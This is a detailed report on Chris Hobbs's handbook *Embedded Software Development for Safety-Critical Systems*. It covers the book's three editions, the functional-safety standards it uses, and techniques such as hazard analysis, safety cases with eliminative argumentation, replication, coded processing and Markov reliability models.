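# Chris Hobbs's "Embedded Software Development for Safety-Critical Systems" and its three editions

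## The book, its standards, its editions and its readers

*Embedded Software Development for Safety-Critical Systems* is a handbook by the programmer Chris Hobbs. Embedded software runs inside a device, such as a car's braking system or a hospital pump, rather than on a general-purpose computer. A system is safety-critical if its behaviour could injure people or damage the environment. CRC Press published the handbook in 2015 and revised editions in 2019 and 2025. Hobbs wrote it for designers, programmers and verification engineers who know embedded development well but now have to satisfy a safety standard and defend their work to an outside assessor.

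That readership has grown as software has spread into ordinary products. In *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an episode of the *Embedded* podcast from about mid-2022, the engineer Elecia White asked Hobbs what a safety-critical system is, and he gave the example of soft-drink machines. Newer machines mix each drink to order, and a program that dispenses too much caffeine could poison the customer. Hobbs had also worked on robot vacuum cleaners, which could fall down the stairs and kill a child at the bottom if the software fails to stop them at the top.

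### Hobbs and the QNX course

Hobbs spent about fifteen years at QNX, the part of BlackBerry that makes a real-time operating system for cars, trains, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plant. He worked in the group that develops the kernel, the core of the operating system, and was particularly responsible for making sure it met its safety requirements. The book grew out of the text for a three-day QNX training module. According to the publisher's page for the third edition, he left full-time employment at QNX in February 2024 and has since continued the same work as a consultant and as a visiting researcher at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. He also edits guidance documents for two safety working groups, one on assurance cases and one on complex systems. His other books are for pilots; an earlier publisher's biography mentions a textbook for the Canadian commercial licence.

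Hobbs's interest in the subject began with an incident he recounts in the first edition's opening chapter. In the late 1980s he was managing the development of telecommunications equipment. Before connecting a technician's equipment to an external line, the software tested the line for high voltage and left the relays open if it found any. A programmer reading the code noticed that under very unusual conditions the software could skip the test. Management wanted to ship anyway, arguing that high voltages were rare and that the test would be skipped even more rarely. Hobbs refused to sign the release documents and passed the decision to his boss, who also refused. The delay cost a great deal of money. Hobbs writes that at the time he had no technique for assessing the probabilities involved and reaching a decision he could justify.

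### Certification and safety integrity levels

Certification is an independent assessor's confirmation that a product or a process meets a standard. The organisations that write the standards do not issue certificates. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes several of the standards in the book, says in the foreword to a draft of its main safety standard that it does not attest conformity and leaves that work to independent certification bodies (IEC, 2025). A component can have its own certificate, as the QNX operating system does. Hobbs therefore invents two companies, one building a safety-critical device and the other supplying a component for it, to show how such firms can work together under the standards.

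IEC 61508, the standard on which many others are based, grades the demands on a safety function by safety integrity level, or SIL. In *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, a set of slides from the University of Glasgow, Johnson quotes the underlying definition of safety integrity as the probability that a system will carry out its safety functions properly under all specified conditions over a given period. The four levels run from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. The standard has two tables of numerical targets, one for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shut-off valve, and one for functions in frequent or continuous use, such as steering. For continuous operation, SIL 3 requires fewer than 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level tightens the limit tenfold.

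By this report's own arithmetic, one device running continuously at exactly the SIL 3 limit would fail dangerously about once in 1,140 years. A million such devices running at the same time would produce a dangerous failure every ten hours.

Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reprints text from the IEC, defines the level as a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one. The common phrase "SIL 3 product" is therefore shorthand, as is Hobbs's statement to Embedded that the standard assigns a level to "your product". A developer who buys a component with a SIL certificate still has to work out which functions of the finished device need which level.

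### What each standard governs

Hobbs cites an estimate by John McDermid and Andrew Rae that there are several hundred standards related to safety engineering. He builds the first edition around IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and IEC 62304, and uses others, including the railway standard EN 50128, only occasionally to support an argument. The publisher's description gives EN 50128 the same prominence as the other three, which may lead a railway developer to expect more than Hobbs promises in the opening chapter.

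IEC 61508 is a standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system's control functions working correctly. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems and is mainly associated with industrial control. According to IEC (2010), it is meant to help committees write standards for particular sectors and to give developers a standard to follow in sectors that have none of their own. WinCC OA's *IEC 61508*, documentation from a vendor of industrial software, lists the car, railway and medical standards among those derived from IEC 61508, along with others for machinery and the process industry.

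The edition of IEC 61508 in force dates from 2010, and its replacement is very close. Hobbs expected a new edition in 2022, but only a first committee draft appeared that autumn. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, announced it to a mailing list of safety specialists, warning that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". A draft for voting followed in February 2025, and IEC registered the final draft of the software part in June 2026. Voting on that draft closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC (2026) had not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts publication in early 2027. The page is out of date in places (it still lists the 2025 voting draft as forthcoming), but its forecast is consistent with the November vote.

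The changes will matter to Hobbs's readers. Part 1 of the new edition of the standard has more detailed requirements for staff competence and for the independence of the people who check the work. Its scope also includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, but mostly refers readers to other guidance for requirements. In Part 3, on software, IEC has moved the analysis of software failures from the final assessment to the architectural design, when problems are easier to fix. Part 3 also adds requirements for regression testing (re-running tests after a change) and for off-line tools such as compilers. All three editions of the handbook appeared before this text was final, although the February 2025 draft was in circulation before the third came out.

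ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. ISO's *Road vehicles* covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It deals with hazards that arise when these systems malfunction, but not with how well they perform when nothing is wrong, which ISO 21448 addresses. The current edition, ISO (2018), is under review. The third edition is at a much earlier stage than its IEC counterpart. The comment period on the second working draft of the vocabulary part closed in March 2026, and ISO also lists the part on production and operation as a working draft.

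The forecast date for the new ISO 26262 has slipped. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the British vehicle-engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely date. By July 2026, Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gave the second quarter of 2028 and reported that the software part had drawn the most comments, about 300. According to HORIBA MIRA, one reason for the revision is that the standard was written for separate systems such as braking or steering, but carmakers now run many functions on a few central computers. This makes it harder to say where one system ends and the next begins.

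IEC 62304 governs the software in medical devices, and the first edition discusses it together with ISO 14971, the medical standard for risk management. EN 50128 covers software for railway control and protection systems such as signalling, and EN 50657 covers software on board trains. EN 50716, published in 2023, replaces both railway standards.

### Prescriptive and goal-based standards

Throughout his discussion of standards, Hobbs distinguishes prescriptive standards from goal-based ones. A prescriptive standard specifies which techniques to use, and his examples are IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50128. Their tables mark techniques as recommended, highly recommended or not recommended, and a developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and show that the substitute is better. A goal-based standard requires a justified argument that the product is safe but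 lets the developer choose the techniques. His example is UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles and similar products.

Hobbs's main complaint about prescriptive standards is that they are dated. He told Embedded that a standard takes 10 to 15 years to bring in, so its tables oblige developers to use techniques of that age. His point has grown stronger since then, because the 2010 text of IEC 61508 has now stood for sixteen years. He also said that QNX considered one technique useless and argued its case at each certification for several years. Eventually arguing became more trouble than doing the work, so the company hired a group of students to carry out the technique and satisfy the requirement. The story sits oddly with the first edition, in which Hobbs warns against treating a standard's requirements as hoops for a project to jump through, but it shows how strong the incentive to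 do so is.

Some in the industry would not accept the label. HORIBA MIRA describes ISO 26262 as a process framework that specifies "what" developers must do but not necessarily "how", and blames "tick box" mentalities on the people applying it. Hobbs's account allows for this reading, since a developer may always justify a different technique. The two views differ less over the text of the standard than over what happens in an assessment, where justifying a different technique takes longer than ticking a box. The QNX story is good evidence for Hobbs's view of assessments, though it is one company's experience and he did not name the technique.

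Hobbs accepts that goal-based standards are harder for both developer and assessor, because without a checklist the developer has to construct an argument and the assessor has to judge it. He prefers them because he thinks they are more honest. He also thinks the older, prescriptive standards can help a developer such as a medical start-up spun out of a university, with code written by students who left three years ago, which can use one as a guideline on how to build a system at all.

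### How Hobbs chose the techniques

The tables in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 list far more techniques than one book could explain. In the first edition's opening chapter, Hobbs says he chose techniques that at least one of the two standards explicitly recommends (he thinks he made a single exception), that he had used directly himself, and that most of the companies he had recently visited were not already using.

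The third criterion shapes the book most. It excludes ordinary good practice, such as interface testing, on the assumption that experienced developers already know it, so the handbook supplements a standard and cannot replace one. The second limits the selection to one engineer's experience, much of it with an operating system. The first ties the contents to tables that Hobbs considers out of date, so the book includes at least one chapter he does not much believe in. When White said she was surprised to find Markov models in the book (they represent a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them), Hobbs answered that he would not push the method, that he had included it because the standards require it, and that it might not be in the third edition.

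Hobbs is generally sceptical of received wisdom. He opens the first edition by declining to repeat the familiar claim that bugs cost exponentially more to fix the later a team finds them. He had read *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, in which Laurent Bossavit finds the reasoning behind that claim circular, because companies that expect late fixes to be expensive set up procedures that make them expensive. Hobbs says he hopes to shake readers' faith in other such "leprechauns".

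### The three editions

| Edition | Date | Length | Standards in the publisher's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2015; e-book reissue 2017 | 344 pages (2017 e-book) | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, EN 50128, IEC 62304 |
| Second | 9 August 2019 | 385 pages | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, EN 50128, EN 50657, IEC 62304 |
| Third | 17 September 2025; copyright 2026 | 372 pages | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, EN 50716, UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, IEC 62304 |

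The British Library catalogues the 2017 e-book of Hobbs's book as the first edition, though its date could lead a buyer to mistake it for a revision. The third edition has a 2026 copyright date, but a bookseller's listing dates the paperback to September 2025.

For a car developer, the important difference is between the first and second editions, because the first, in either form, predates the 2018 text of ISO 26262. A railway developer has more reason to want the third edition, the only one whose description includes EN 50716. The third edition also adds UL 4600 on autonomous products, ISO 21448 on harm that occurs without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

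It is harder to establish how far Hobbs reorganised the book between editions. The British Library's detailed record of the 2015 edition lists 21 chapters and three appendices, on Goal Structuring Notation (a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree), Bayesian belief networks (graphs of uncertain statements) and mathematical notation. The record for the 2019 edition lists the same sequence of chapters and one more appendix, titled "Calculating (2+3)+4".

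The publisher's page for the third edition has the same contents list as its page for the second, down to a missing full stop after the number 10 and a stray space in the heading of Appendix C, so somebody probably copied it. An e-book retailer's listing for the third edition calls Part 5 "Implementation" instead of "Coding" and Part 6 "Implementation Verification" instead of "Verification". The retailer's list is the better source for the part names because it starts with the cover and half-title pages, which suggests that it comes from the e-book file itself. It has no chapter titles, however, so the third edition's chapters remain unconfirmed. The "Markov Models" chapter on the publisher's page is weak evidence that Hobbs kept it.

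### Reception

The publisher's advertising relies on one sentence from Stephen Thomas, an engineer who founded and edits FunctionalSafetyEngineer.com: "I highly recommend Mr. Hobbs' book." Thomas works in the field, so his opinion has some value, but he was writing about the first edition, and the publisher chose which sentence to quote.

White is a more informative source. She teaches a course called Making Embedded Systems and invited Hobbs to speak in its lecture series. She had plainly read the book with care. She already knew the answer to a number puzzle he uses to demonstrate confirmation bias, she asked about the passage on engineers' legal liability, and Hobbs conceded a point when she objected to the Markov chapter. Although she was interviewing Hobbs rather than reviewing his book, her invitation shows that a working engineer found it worth teaching from.

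QNX's *Get a Free Functional Safety Book by Chris Hobbs* offers the book to people who meet the company's safety staff or explore its training. QNX mails one copy after each meeting and decides which requests to accept. The offer is marketing by Hobbs's former employer, and is more evidence of the book's value to QNX's sales staff than of its quality.

Hobbs was the least enthusiastic of them all, saying of reading books like his own, "It's not going to really help that amount." White had asked him how someone might enter the field, and he described three kinds of skill: software engineering in general, knowledge of a particular industry such as railways or medical devices, and safety-critical work itself. He said employers look for at least two and will not find all three in one person. When he once spoke to an audience full of academics, only one, from Waterloo, said he taught safety-critical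 embedded programming, so most people learn it on the job.

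## Analysing hazards and arguing that the product is safe

### Safety culture

Hobbs discusses safety culture before any technique because, he writes, the standards were meant for people already working in such a culture. He introduces the idea by quoting the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who says that a safety culture "allows the boss to hear bad news". An annex to ISO 26262 gives more practical examples. In the first edition Hobbs picks out groupthink as a sign of a poor culture, and intellectual diversity and the disclosure of potential risks as signs of a good one. In the second edition he replaces disclosure with a reward system that penalises dangerous short cuts.

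Talking to Embedded, he added two more signs of a poor culture from the same annex: heavy dependence on testing at the end of development, and rewards that favour cost and schedule over safety. He said programmers are not used to a quality they cannot measure, so all they can do is look for examples. He gave the example that, at the companies he worked for, the annual bonus depended on on-time delivery for ordinary systems but never for safety-critical ones.

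By this standard, the telecommunications company of the 1980s had a mixed culture, since management pressed for the release but Hobbs and his boss felt able to refuse. Hobbs asks, but does not answer, whether passing the decision upward would have absolved him morally or legally if the company had shipped the equipment and it had injured someone. He says that any developer on a safety-critical product has a duty to raise safety concerns and a right to know how to assess a risk.

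### Hazard and risk analysis

A project that needs certification typically starts with a hazard and risk analysis. Hobbs explained the steps to Embedded using the example of an iceberg. The iceberg is the hazard, which is passive, and the risk is that a ship runs into it. (Some standards call the collision itself the hazard, so a team has to check the vocabulary of its own standard.) The team then looks for a way to mitigate the risk, and Hobbs's deliberately silly suggestion is to paint the iceberg yellow so that crews can see it. Anything that mitigates a risk becomes a safety requirement, so the team adds the yellow paint to the specification. The paint does not help at night, and the team has to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable.

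Teams find hazards by brainstorming, using guide words to structure the session. For each part of the system, the team takes a word such as "none", "too early" or "too late" and asks what would happen if, for example, no memory were available or the camera's input arrived too late. An assessor pointed Hobbs to a standard that describes the method. He thought it "pretty useless" until his team tried it, and QNX came to use it extensively. He still regards it as only a way of organising a brainstorm, which depends on the people in the room. His wife has told him that engineers are not imaginative enough and that someone else should think up the awkward cases.

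The guide words fit Hobbs's iceberg example well, although he did not apply them to it. With "none", a team might ask what happens when there is no light, and so discover the problem with yellow paint. With "too late", it might realise that a lookout may see the iceberg only when the ship can no longer turn. The team might then add two safety requirements, a lamp on the iceberg and a speed limit in icy water. Each would leave some risk, because a lamp can fail and a captain can ignore the limit.

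This could go on forever, so the team needs a rule for stopping. In a 2015 lecture that he and Chris McPhee wrote up for TIM Review, Hobbs said that a system cannot be safe, only safe enough, and described three ways of deciding:

- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practical"): society decides which risks are unacceptable and which are broadly acceptable. Between the two, the developer weighs the cost of further mitigation, often against a monetary value for a human life.
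- GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"): a new system must carry no more risk overall than an equivalent existing one.
- MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality"): a new system must not add more than a set amount to people's underlying likelihood of accidental death, which varies by country.

GAMAB is hard to apply to a new kind of product, because there may be no equivalent to compare it with. Under any of these rules, the developer trades safety against usefulness. Hobbs told Embedded that a car that never moves is safe, and that he sometimes thinks of the safety standards as "usefulness standards" because they let developers make a safe system useful.

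### The safety case

The hazard analysis shows what the product must do to be safe enough. The safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product does it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Goal-based standards such as UL 4600 mainly require a safety case.

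Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) sets out the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. Hobbs showed White a tree for a product like his own operating system. The part he described looks like this:

- The product is sufficiently safe for deployment, if the customer uses it as the safety manual specifies.
  - We have identified the hazards and risks.
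  - We have adequately mitigated them.
  - The customer can use the product safely.
    - If a customer reports a bug in 25 years' time, we can reproduce it.
    - Customer support is adequate.
    - The documentation is adequate.
  - We developed the product under a controlled process.

Another branch contains the claim that the residual risks are acceptable. Below it is a more specific claim, that the company has a plan for tracing those risks while customers use the product. Only this second claim makes it clear that the evidence to ask for is the plan itself.

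Hobbs insists that the team agree on the whole argument before anyone looks for evidence. A team that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around what it has found. He shows the stakeholders the argument tree without any evidence and asks whether evidence for every branch would convince them. They usually ask for something more, and he adds it.

### Confirmation bias and recorded doubt

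The underlying problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for evidence that supports what one already believes. Hobbs demonstrates it with a number puzzle. He shows an audience the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to find the rule by proposing further numbers. They try 12, 14 and 16, which all work, and suggest that the rule is even numbers. After trying 18, 20 and 22, they suggest that the rule is to add two. Both suggestions are wrong. Some groups have got past 40 before someone proposed 137 to be awkward. That works too, because the rule is that each number must be larger than the one before. Every earlier number fitted the theory of the person proposing it, so none could have shown that the theory was wrong.

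An engineer who has to show that a system is safe is in the same position. QNX therefore asked its engineers for evidence that the system was not safe, which the team would then try to eliminate. This method, eliminative argumentation, came from John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, sort doubts by what they attack. A doubt may rebut a claim (the valve will open, unless it is stuck), undermine the evidence (all the tests passed, but on a different version of the system) or undercut the reasoning that connects the two. Any doubt the team cannot resolve stays in the safety case as residual doubt, where an assessor can see it.

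QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. It then used the new method for the 2018 certification. Hobbs told Embedded that the new question exposed "an additional 25 or so problems". *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) says there were "more than twenty", some procedural and some technical. QNX fixed the trivial ones at once. For those that needed longer changes of process, it made thirteen concession requests, in which it admitted to the certification body that it did not fully comply with the standard and set out a plan to do so.

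One of his examples shows why the new question worked. QNX required programmers to publish the results of static analysis (an automatic check of the code without running it) whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, they had said they followed the process when asked, and a sample of reviews seemed to confirm it. When they were instead asked if they could think of any occasion when the process was *not* followed, some recalled that programmers did not always publish new results after revising and resubmitting a change. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

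Hobbs does not say in either account what counted as one problem, how serious most of the problems were or how many had arisen since the 2016 safety case. He reports no second team using the old method in 2018, so some of the problems may have been found more because of the extra attention than because of the new question. He also concedes that ordinary audits could have found every example in the paper, but six rounds of audits had not done so, and the static analysis story plausibly explains why. The figure of 25 is best read as one company's experience with one product.

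GSN has since gained a way to express doubt. Hobbs said that QNX took its results to the people who maintain the notation, and the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) lists "dialectic" among the changes to version 3. This extension lets an author add a counter-claim to the tree and mark the claim it defeats.

### Goal Structuring Notation or a Bayesian belief network

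For years QNX wrote every safety case twice, once in GSN because external auditors expected it, and once as a Bayesian belief network (BBN) to convince its own safety engineers. Hobbs wrote in a 2019 paper that GSN had almost no way to express doubt, could not show that one piece of evidence mattered more than another, and had no numbers. A BBN offers all three, but it can turn guesses such as "about 60%" into a confidence of 78.73662772635%, which looks far more exact than it is. The BBNs had also failed to reveal the problems discovered in 2018, so quantifying doubt had not been enough to make people voice it. QNX found that a single GSN case using eliminative argumentation could satisfy both audiences.

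Hobbs did not give up on numbers. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, add them to the GSN tree. Each piece of evidence has two values: x, the confidence that the evidence is correct, and v, how strongly it would support the claim if it were. Where each piece supports the claim independently, the confidence in the claim is

P = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − x₁v₁)(1 − x₂v₂)…

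where k is the confidence the team would have with no evidence at all. In their example, a team wants to show that an algorithm is correct. It is 90% sure of its test results, but testing can cover so few cases that the results give only 17% support. It also has a formal proof that would settle the matter (100% support), but no expert has checked it, so confidence in the proof is 50%. With k at zero, the formula gives about 58%. Perfect confidence in the tests would raise this by less than one percentage point, while 90% confidence in the proof would raise it to about 92%. The team should clearly get the proof checked.

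In any tree, one fault can affect several branches at once, and the same paper deals with this weakness. The authors had seen it happen when someone discovered, after a safety case was issued, that a piece of test equipment was out of calibration. They wrote a program to look for such connections and ran it on a railway example with 58 claims. It flagged a fictional reviewer, Jane Green, for approving a 29-page report in under three hours. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the main claim by 67.68%.

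Hobbs and his co-authors respond to the criticism of false precision by treating the numbers as starting points and comparing ratios. This is a fair defence when the aim is to find weak spots, although "67.68%" is more exact than the guesses behind it. It would not justify quoting the final figure as the probability that a product is safe. A developer preparing a first safety case would gain more from using GSN and writing down the doubts, and can add numbers later to decide where further work would help most.

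### Certified components and SOUP

Much of the evidence in a safety case may come from another company. Hobbs invents two firms, Alpha Device Corporation, which makes a device for a carmaker, and Beta Component Incorporated, which hopes to sell Alpha an operating system. Beta knows that the sale depends on certification to ISO 26262. Buying a certified component does not reduce Alpha's liability, because the device manufacturer is responsible for everything in the device. Beta's certificate can support one branch of Alpha's safety case, but Alpha still has to argue for the rest.

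The alternative is SOUP, "software of unknown provenance", whose development is not documented as the standard requires. Hobbs discussed the choice in *Clear SOUP And COTS Software Can Reliably Serve Safety-Critical Systems* (2012), an article for the magazine Electronic Design. (COTS means "commercial off-the-shelf".) He points out that IEC 62304 also counts as SOUP any software not developed for the medical device in question, which would include a certified operating system. He cares about how much the buyer can inspect. SOUP is "clear" if the source code, fault history and record of use are available, and "opaque" if the supplier keeps them private. Much commercial software is opaque. Linux is clear, but open-source projects rarely document how they design and verify their code, and most do not write a safety manual, so the device maker has to do that work.

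Hobbs also argues that a product may be safer with SOUP than without it, since a component written from scratch has no record of use in the field. However, a record of use has to be very long to be strong evidence. For 99% confidence that a component meets SIL 3, he cites a figure from IEC 61508 of 4.6 × 10^8 fault-free hours, or about 52,500 devices running for a year. He concludes that a certified component from an experienced vendor can shorten the approval process. He worked for such a vendor when he wrote this, but his checklist is useful whoever the supplier is. In it, he advises buyers to ask for the safety manual, the limits on the vendor's safety claims and the way the vendor collected its data on use, and to find another supplier if there is no safety manual.

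### Objections to safety cases

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins groups the problems she identifies into confirmation bias, assurance added after the design is finished, and paperwork for its own sake. All three appear in Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The organisations involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and Haddon-Cave called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, so his review supports improving safety cases as much as it supports Leveson's criticisms.

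One reply to the criticism about bias is that safety cases are no worse than the alternatives. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, argued that assessors read much the same documents whether or not anyone calls them a safety case, and are open to the same psychological effects. That may be true of assessors, but it does not help the author of a safety case, who has to argue for one side. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but accept that the one about bias is credible. Recording doubts is the better answer, though an incomplete one because, as Diemert and colleagues admit, it only changes the question to whether the list of doubts is complete. In Hawkins's process, the developer has to look for challenges to each level of the argument after adding it and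 before going further.

The complaint about timing is easier to answer, because a team need not leave the safety case until last. Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024), in *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, recommend starting it early and extending it during the project. The team can then use the unfinished argument to help derive safety requirements, choose an architecture and concentrate testing where it will be most useful. They say they have seen the benefits in the car, aerospace, energy, nuclear and rail industries, and they describe a project in which an early start saved work. Joyce and Diemert have a commercial interest in the advice, because they work for Critical Systems Labs, which sells a tool for writing safety cases. The advice still makes sense, since a doubt about the architecture takes much less work to act on before anyone has built it.

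Hobbs partly agrees about paperwork. He told *Embedded* that producing it does not make a system any better, and he suggests generating much of it semi-automatically and starting each safety case from a template. Templates carry risks too. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues describe a safety case for the system that protects CERN's particle collider, and warn that real arguments look quite different from published examples with generic claims such as "All hazards have been identified". Hobbs's demonstration tree has a very similar claim at the top. A team that copied the tree and attached whatever documents it had would repeat the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case.

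A safety case can also stay in use after the product or service is approved. *The Safety Case as a Process Driver* (Hobbs, 2024) describes a Canadian flight school that treated each incident report as a challenge to its safety case. The school took corrective action after considering each challenge, and updated the argument as its procedures changed.

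## Designing, estimating failure and checking the software

Much of the evidence in a safety case concerns the software itself. In the first edition, Hobbs groups the techniques for producing this evidence by the stage at which a team needs them: design patterns, tools for checking whether the design is good enough, and methods for writing and checking the code.

### Usefulness, safety and the safe state

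Besides balancing safety against usefulness, a designer has to balance availability against reliability. In *The Dangers of Over-Engineering a Safe System*, a 2013 white paper for QNX, Hobbs divides a system's dependability into availability (how often it responds in time) and reliability (how often the response is correct). His example is the controller of an imaginary driverless train. Two processors work out separately whether the train may run, and a gate lets it run only while both answers are yes. Otherwise the train goes to its design safe state, the state a system enters when something is wrong, which for a train usually means standing still. This makes the controller more reliable but less available, because every false alarm stops the train.

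A stopped train is not entirely safe, because the trains behind it have less room. Hobbs also warns that if a sensor keeps reporting that one of twelve doors is open, staff who are tired of false alarms may bypass it, assuming that the door must be shut like the other eleven. Some systems have no safe state. A riderless bicycle falls over if its controller stops it, so the controller has to give correct answers without a break.

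The length of each interruption matters as well as the total downtime. Flight controls that are available 99.999% of the time are unavailable for about five minutes a year. Hobbs points out in *Building Functional Safety into Complex Software Systems, Part II* (2011) that a single five-minute interruption could be catastrophic, while a million interruptions of 316 microseconds might go unnoticed.

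### Detecting errors

Safety engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" in narrower senses than everyday speech does. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it can cause, and a failure is wrong behaviour seen from outside. In Hobbs's example, a programmer who needs ten bytes of memory types 100 by mistake, which wastes space but probably does no harm. If the programmer types 1 instead, the program may overwrite neighbouring data, and the device may then misbehave.

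No team finds every fault, so the design needs defences further along this chain. One is to isolate the safety-critical parts, so that an error in a car's entertainment system cannot reach the instrument panel. Another is to watch for behaviour that should never happen. Hobbs describes a lift controller that can carry its passengers up and down forever without opening the doors. A counter that forces the doors open after a set number of trips would contain this fault even if nobody had found it. A third defence is rejuvenation, or restarting software before small errors can build up. Aircraft need little extra provision for this, because few flight control systems run for more than 20 hours at a stretch.

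Extra error detection sometimes does little to reduce dangerous failures. In the train example, a customer wants to use the controller in La Paz, more than 4,100 metres above sea level, where the flow of neutrons that corrupt computer memory is about 11 times that in Rome. Hobbs simulated the controller with and without a program that scans the memory for errors, and the rate of dangerous failures hardly changed. A full scan of two gigabytes would take about 23 hours. He suggests having both processors recalculate when their results differ, if the train's speed leaves time, because a temporary memory error is unlikely to recur.

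### Replication and diversification

Replication means running several copies of the same component, while diversification means using different components in the hope that they will not all fail in the same way. Hobbs told Embedded about a customer who planned to pair an Arm processor with an x86 one, and QNX with a rival operating system. The customer's reason was that processors have bugs, with some 20 pages of known ones for a single chip. Hobbs answered that these were "Heisenbugs", which appear unpredictably and are hard to reproduce, rather than "Bohrbugs", which appear every time. The last Bohrbug he could remember in a processor was the Pentium's faulty division in the mid-1990s. Two identical processors are unlikely to hit a Heisenbug at the same instant, so he thought a matching pair would almost certainly be enough.

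That is a good argument about hardware, but identical processors usually run identical software, so one bug can affect both. For the train controller, Hobbs assumes that each processor gives a wrong answer up to 10^-4 times per hour and that an error in one has a 70% chance of appearing in the other. His simulation gives only about 8 dangerous failures per billion hours, just inside the SIL 4 limit of 10. That result is hard to reconcile with his assumptions, because the gate has no disagreement to detect when both processors make the same mistake, and 70% of 10^-4 per hour is 70,000 shared errors per billion hours. The result can hold only if almost all of those errors stop the train. A team copying the design should estimate the shared errors separately.

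It should also check the terminology. Hobbs calls this design "two out of two" because both processors must agree before the train can run, while IEC 61508 calls it "one out of two" because either processor can stop the train.

Writing the software twice gives limited protection, because separately written versions can fail on the same input. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, review a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same requirements. More than one program failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times better than a single version. However, diverse software does not protect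 against a mistake in the shared requirements.

### Coded processing

A cheaper option is coded processing, in which a single processor checks its own arithmetic. Hobbs told Embedded that a customer had used it to run safety-critical calculations on uncertified hardware. According to *Experiences with Software-based Soft-Error Mitigation Using AN-Codes*, the simplest form is the AN code, named after a constant key, A, and a value, N. The program multiplies every value by A, calculates with the multiplied values and checks that the result is still a multiple of A.

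For example, with A = 97, the calculation (2 + 3) + 4 uses the coded values 194, 291 and 388, which add up to 873. This is 9 × 97, so the program accepts the answer 9. If stray radiation flips the bit worth 4 in the sum, 873 becomes 877. Dividing by 97 then leaves a remainder of 4, so the program rejects the result. A single flipped bit changes a number by a power of two, which is never divisible by 97, so the check catches every such flip. Corruption of many bits would go undetected about one time in 97. Hobbs spoke of checking a calculation "to within one in a million", which would need a multiplier of around a million.

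The simple code misses some mistakes. If the processor adds the 3 again instead of the 4, the sum is 776, or 8 × 97, which passes the check. Fuller versions add a different number to each variable, and another that changes with time, so that the program can also detect swapped or out-of-date values.

In the second edition, Hobbs added an appendix called "Calculating (2+3)+4". The title suggests that the appendix is about coded processing, but the published contents list does not confirm this.

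### Markov models

To choose between designs, a team has to estimate how often each would fail. A Markov model does this with a set of states and the rates of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. MathPages' *Markov Modeling for Reliability* says the method's main advantage over fault trees is that it easily accounts for inspection and repair.

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Hobbs. A system has two units and works as long as either does. Each fails at a rate λ of 10^-4 per hour, and a repair takes 10 hours on average, so the repair rate μ is 0.1 per hour. The model has three states: both units working, one working and none working. Either unit can fail first, so the system leaves the first state at a rate of 2λ. In the long run it spends a fraction of about 2λ/μ, or 0.002, of its time with one unit working. The remaining unit fails at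 rate λ during that time, so both units are down about

2λ²/μ = 2 × 10^-7

times per hour. Halving the repair time halves this to 10^-7, the limit for SIL 3.

If 1% of failures affect both units at once, through a cause such as a power surge or a shared bug, that adds 1% of 10^-4, or 10^-6, failures per hour.

| Average repair time | Double failures per hour, independent failures only | With 1% of failures shared |
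|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 × 10^-7 | 1.2 × 10^-6 |
| 5 hours | 1 × 10^-7 | 1.1 × 10^-6 |

Faster repairs now make almost no difference, and the team would do better to look for the shared causes.

Smith (2017), in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, considers the traditional use of Markov models for redundant systems "fundamentally flawed". Repairs are not random, because a single crew will keep working on the first unit when the second fails. In the illustration, this hardly changes how often both units are down, but it does change how long they stay down. If every repair takes exactly 10 hours, the crew will on average be halfway through the first repair when the second unit fails, so about five hours remain, whereas the Markov model assumes another 10.

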